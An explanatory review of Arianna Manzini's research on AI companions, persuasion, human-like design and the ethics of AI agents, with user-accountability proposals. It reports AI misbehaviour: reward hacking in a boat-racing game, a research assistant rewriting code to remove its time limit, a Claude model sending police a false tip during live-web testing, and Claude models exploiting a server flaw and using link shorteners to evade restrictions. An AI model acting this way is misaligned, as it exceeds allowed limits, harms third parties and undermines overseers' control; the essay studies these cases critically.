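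The warmer versions produced no detectable gain or loss in emotional or social health. The experiment supports the paper's concern that first impressions poorly predict what people will value later, and that design can shape the desire for more. It gives much less support to the idea that these attachments harm the average adult. Feeling sad when a chat ends is also very different from being unable to leave, and results from a few minutes of use a day may not apply to heavy or vulnerable users.

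In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

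Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to such a comparison. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness relative to the shorter one (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03) and led people to meet more others in person. Yet 84.4% had mainly used AI for productivity, and some participants said they had asked other people for help while they were without it. An assistant may therefore displace human contact even when its user feels no attachment to it. *The Code That Binds Us* mentions this social downside only briefly because it concentrates on the bond between user and assistant.

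"Dependence" may also be too strong a word for much of this. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but did not find that they amounted to true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. The review describes a wide spectrum of involvement, as Manzini and colleagues had. Their spectrum begins with something like a child's fondness for a toy, and their recommendations on dependence fit the far end of it best.

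### Persuasion and human-like design

Seliem El-Sayed and Sasha Brown led the work on persuasion, and Manzini was eighth of its twenty authors. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair a person's decisions. Both can have harmful outcomes (honest advice about diet might contribute to an eating disorder), but only manipulation also does harm in the process, by undermining the person's ability to decide. The paper lists six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to something that is not human), personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as threats,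 and changes to how choices appear, such as a preset default. Rapport and personalisation can be used for either kind of persuasion. An assistant might give someone with a history of burnout good reasons to rest, or use an anxious person's fears against them. The definitions concern what a system produces and how it is likely to affect people, so they apply to machines that have no intentions. They are harder to apply to mixed cases, such as the paper's example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence but also shames a client about their body. Such cases also complicate the proposed remedies, which include training software to detect manipulation.

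Canfer Akbulut led *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on human-like AI with Manzini as third of five authors. It lists 19 features that can make a system seem human, from saying "I" and having a name to claiming a personal history or affection for the user. The authors identify trust and emotional attachment as the two main routes to near-term harm. Users may reveal private information, defer too readily to the system, or feel guilty about neglecting needs that it does not have. The authors recommend that a system disclose that it is an AI, that developers test human-like features before release, and that they involve users when removing a feature people have grown attached to. They also suggest a short delay before advice appears, so that users can think for themselves first. They caution that not every cue has the same effect, and the later experiment by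 Fang and colleagues supports this. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke with an emotionally expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, although the advantage faded with longer use.

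## Work on the ethics of AI agents since 2025

The 2024 papers dealt mostly with what assistants say to people and how people come to feel about them. In 2025 Manzini co-authored two short papers about systems that also take actions. One covers what these systems change for developers and regulators, and the other covers how an agent should respond to a user who behaves badly.

### Why acting differs from answering

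*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) is a three-page comment for scientists and policymakers in general. *Nature* published it on 7 August 2025. Manzini is the third of its four authors, and the fourth is James Evans, a University of Chicago professor who also holds a visiting post at Google.

One of the paper's examples is a user who tells an assistant to "get me a better mobile phone contract". The assistant retrieves a list from a comparison website, selects a contract, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges for the cancellation fee to come out of the user's bank account. If a chatbot only recommended a contract, the user could spot a mistake before signing, but with an agent the user may not learn of the mistake until it appears on a bank statement.

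It is also less clear who is responsible for the mistake. The paper cites an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. In February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. This is an awkward example for a paper about agents, because the chatbot caused harm by giving wrong information, not by taking an action. But the ruling suggests that a company cannot escape liability by blaming its software, and the sums at stake will grow once the software can spend money and sign contracts.

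### Agents that misread or exceed their instructions

The comment first raises a long-standing concern in AI safety, that a system may follow an instruction too literally, miss the context or reach the goal in a way nobody wanted. In a well-known case, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game found that it scored more by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points than by finishing the race. The comment also gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant does not recognize that only the in-house team should see the brief, and sends the confidential document outside the firm.

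Asking the lawyer would have prevented that. But an assistant that asks before every step saves no time, and the paper offers no formula for how much an assistant should find out before acting. It suggests that agents check with the user before high-stakes decisions, that developers keep logs of what agents do, and that people have a means of redress when something goes wrong.

Manzini and her co-authors also describe an AI research assistant with a strict time limit that tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of completing the task within it. Questions would not help in this case, because the assistant already had the restriction and treated it as an obstacle. For behaviour like this, they suggest guard rails that halt a dangerous sequence of actions, and mechanistic interpretability, which is research into a model's internal workings that might reveal deception as it happens.

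They also recommend training on people's preferences between responses, so that the model learns which behaviour people consistently endorse. This is the least convincing of the remedies, because people can only judge what they see. In the holiday example from Manzini's paper on trust, the user never saw the hotels that the assistant had passed over. They also warn elsewhere in the comment against agents that sycophantically satisfy short-term preferences.

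The authors propose, as a starting point for oversight, that an agent should not be allowed to do anything its user could not legally do. They acknowledge that the law is often ambiguous or does not address a situation. If an anxious user reports symptoms, for instance, general health information is helpful, but a tailored diagnosis could do harm because the system lacks the subtle signals available to a clinician.

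### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an AI model did something to a police force that resembled the lawyer example. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that the company's staff had not intended.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips, which the model used to submit a false one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which mentioned "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no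 description.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later, and called the delay "unacceptable".

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but the company admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Any list of forbidden actions will leave something out, and a human tester would have known without a list not to carry out a practice task in a murder inquiry. The comment's legal rule would have covered the gap better, since knowingly giving the police false information is an offence in many places. But the model would still have had to recognise that the rule applied, which requires the same grasp of context that it lacked.

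Other cases in the report are closer to the example of the research assistant with a time limit. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given, and judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show that the comment's worry was realistic, but not how common the problem is.

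### Agents as companions

The comment's other main concern is that people will treat agents as social partners. Much of this comes from *The Code That Binds Us*, including the Replika case and the four values of benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. The new element is that agents could act, for example by buying their user a birthday present or being "present" at a graduation through the user's smart glasses. Some people may want an agent that imitates a partner who has died. The authors expect such things to strengthen the sense of a shared life that already builds up over months of conversation. This is plausible, but their only evidence is how people have felt about chatbots.

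Manzini and her co-authors illustrate the developer's power with Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which people raise childlike AI agents and become deeply attached to them. When the company ends its support, they struggle to keep the agents running, often making great personal sacrifices. To avoid this outcome, Manzini and her co-authors want developers to be open about how long a product will last and what it can do, to let users take their data elsewhere, and to accept a duty of care towards people who have invested emotionally or financially.

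Letting users move their data would weaken a company's hold over them, though perhaps less than expected, because a companion's manner depends on the underlying model as well as on the record of past conversations. Replika's users were upset after an update changed the model, and a copy of their old chats would not have restored the previous character.

### What the comment asks for

The authors want developers to rely less on fixed benchmarks and to test agents in conditions that resemble real use. They mention safety sandboxes (closed environments where an agent can do no outside damage), adversarial testing, and randomised trials that follow users over a long period. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues is roughly this last kind of trial.

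The Philadelphia incident shows that realism and containment can conflict in testing. The false tip reached the police because Anthropic was testing its model on live web pages. A sandboxed copy of the site would have protected the police, but testers can only copy situations they anticipate, and nobody seems to have anticipated this one. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, its tests will be safer for outsiders but less like customers' actual use of the product.

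The comment also recommends that developers build secure permission systems and release agents in stages, beginning with trusted testers. It says developers should work with policymakers to agree on technical standards for how agents interact, and perhaps to build agents that monitor other agents. It calls for industry-wide systems for reporting incidents and for certifying that agents are safe before deployment.

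These proposals are sensible but lack detail. The comment does not say who would certify agents, what would count as a pass or whether any of it should be compulsory. It also sets no deadline for reporting incidents, and the Philadelphia police's complaint was about timing. Anthropic notified the police and published an account, but it found the case only by reviewing old transcripts.

### Holding users to account

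In the second paper, *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (October 2025), Lange, Keeling and colleagues argue that an agent's cooperation should depend partly on how its user behaves. Benjamin Lange, who works at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, is the first author, and Manzini is third of four.

Lange and colleagues present their paper as a correction to earlier work, including Manzini's. *The Code That Binds Us* asked what developers owe to users. Lange and colleagues call such considerations important but incomplete, because good human relationships also make demands on both sides. They define accountability as ways of judging people who fail to meet moral standards and imposing sanctions on them. They set aside the separate question of what developers should answer for.

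Friends hold each other to account by speaking up when one of them drinks too much, treats the other with contempt, or is abusive to a waiter. The paper describes corresponding risks in an agent that puts up with everything. Its user may come to harm that a warning could have prevented. People who get used to insulting a machine without consequence may start insulting other people too. And a user who wants a fake pornographic image of someone else may get help making it.

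The analogy has a weak point, because a friend who objects to an insult has been hurt by it, and nobody has shown that insults hurt agents. Lange and colleagues do not claim that they do. Their case against rudeness towards machines therefore rests on the empirical claim that it spills over to people, which they say only "may" happen. They describe the reasons for their graduated approach as normative, not empirical, and call for research on when an agent should respond in these ways. The argument about harm to third parties is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory about habits.

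They propose three responses:

| Response | What the agent does | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Becomes more neutral or gives only basic help | A user is offensive, or shows signs of unhealthy attachment |
| Disengaging | Refuses a request, and may ignore worse ones | A user wants advice on cheating in an exam |
| Discouraging | Gives corrective feedback or prompts the user to reflect | A user asks how to carry out an acid attack |

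Under a principle of proportionality, an agent may respond more strongly to more serious or clearer violations, but it should normally begin with distancing or mild discouragement.

Suppose an agent is switching a man's phone contract, the switch fails, and he swears at it. One outburst is probably frustration, which according to the paper may deserve patience or a more neutral reply, depending on the setting. If he keeps insulting the agent for days, it drops its friendly tone but continues the work. It might briefly explain the change, since, according to the paper, a sudden shift can be jarring, and it might suggest that he reconsider how he is speaking. Then he asks it to write a message to frighten the call-centre worker who refused him a refund. The agent refuses because this puts someone else at risk, though it could still help him write a firm complaint. If he says he wants to find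 the worker's home and hurt her, the agent skips the milder responses, refuses immediately and tries to talk him out of it.

This works well enough for conversation, but the agent in the example is also partway through a task. If it has cancelled the man's old contract and not yet authorised the new one, withdrawing would leave him without a phone. Lange and colleagues treat disengagement as the refusal of particular requests and do not discuss unfinished tasks. An agent should probably finish, or safely reverse, whatever it has begun before it withdraws any help.

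Using distancing to address unhealthy attachment is also questionable. On the paper's account, people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for, and a lonely person who has grown too fond of a chatbot has not wronged anyone. A colder tone might protect such a user, but it could also repeat on a small scale what happened to Replika's customers.

### Whether a product should discipline its customers

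Many people will object that a company should not correct the manners of its paying customers. A bank still gives a rude customer the correct balance. Norms of politeness differ between countries and classes, and a company that enforces its own norms on millions of users has a kind of power that no friend has.

Lange and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but parts of their framework are relevant to it. They defend only a minimal set of norms and do not specify which norms are correct, because they think norms depend on culture and context. They stay neutral on whether agents should ever demand more than the minimum and how to balance a user's autonomy against paternalism. They also want ongoing consultation with affected people, especially vulnerable users.

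That answer is good where third parties are concerned, because a shop may refuse to help a customer injure someone. It is weaker on drinking and self-care, where an adult can reasonably object to a product interfering, and weaker still on politeness. In practice, the developer will have to write even a minimal set of norms into the system. This is harder for a general-purpose agent, as the paper acknowledges, because it has no fixed role to indicate which norms apply. The suggestion that uncooperative users might get "lower-level support" is particularly risky. Unless the agent tells them, they will have paid for a worse service without knowing it, which would be a poor basis for the trust that Manzini's earlier paper discussed. The paper recommends brief explanations "where possible", but they should be compulsory when service is reduced.

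Anthropic had already released a similar feature. In August 2025 it announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end a conversation in its consumer chat service if a user was persistently harmful or abusive. The models were to do so only if the user asked them to, or as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user had failed, which fits the principle of starting gently.

Anthropic, however, developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare, whereas Lange and colleagues appeal only to the good of users and other people. Anthropic also told its models not to end a conversation when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. The accountability paper has no such exception, although it says that simple disengagement may be wrong in morally complex situations. The feature is a very mild sanction, since the user can open a new chat immediately, and this answers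 much of the complaint about disciplining customers. But because it stops one abusive exchange and can hardly teach anyone better habits, it does little of what Lange and colleagues want accountability to do.

### The record after October 2025

The accountability paper is the latest entry in the publication list *Arianna Manzini*, which includes at least 14 papers from 2022 to 2025. No later paper or press quotation had been found by December 2026. Talks and interviews are harder to trace, so Manzini may have spoken publicly since the paper appeared.

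The *Nature* comment of August 2025, the most recent dated source for Manzini's job title, lists Manzini as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. The October paper lists the same employer but no title.
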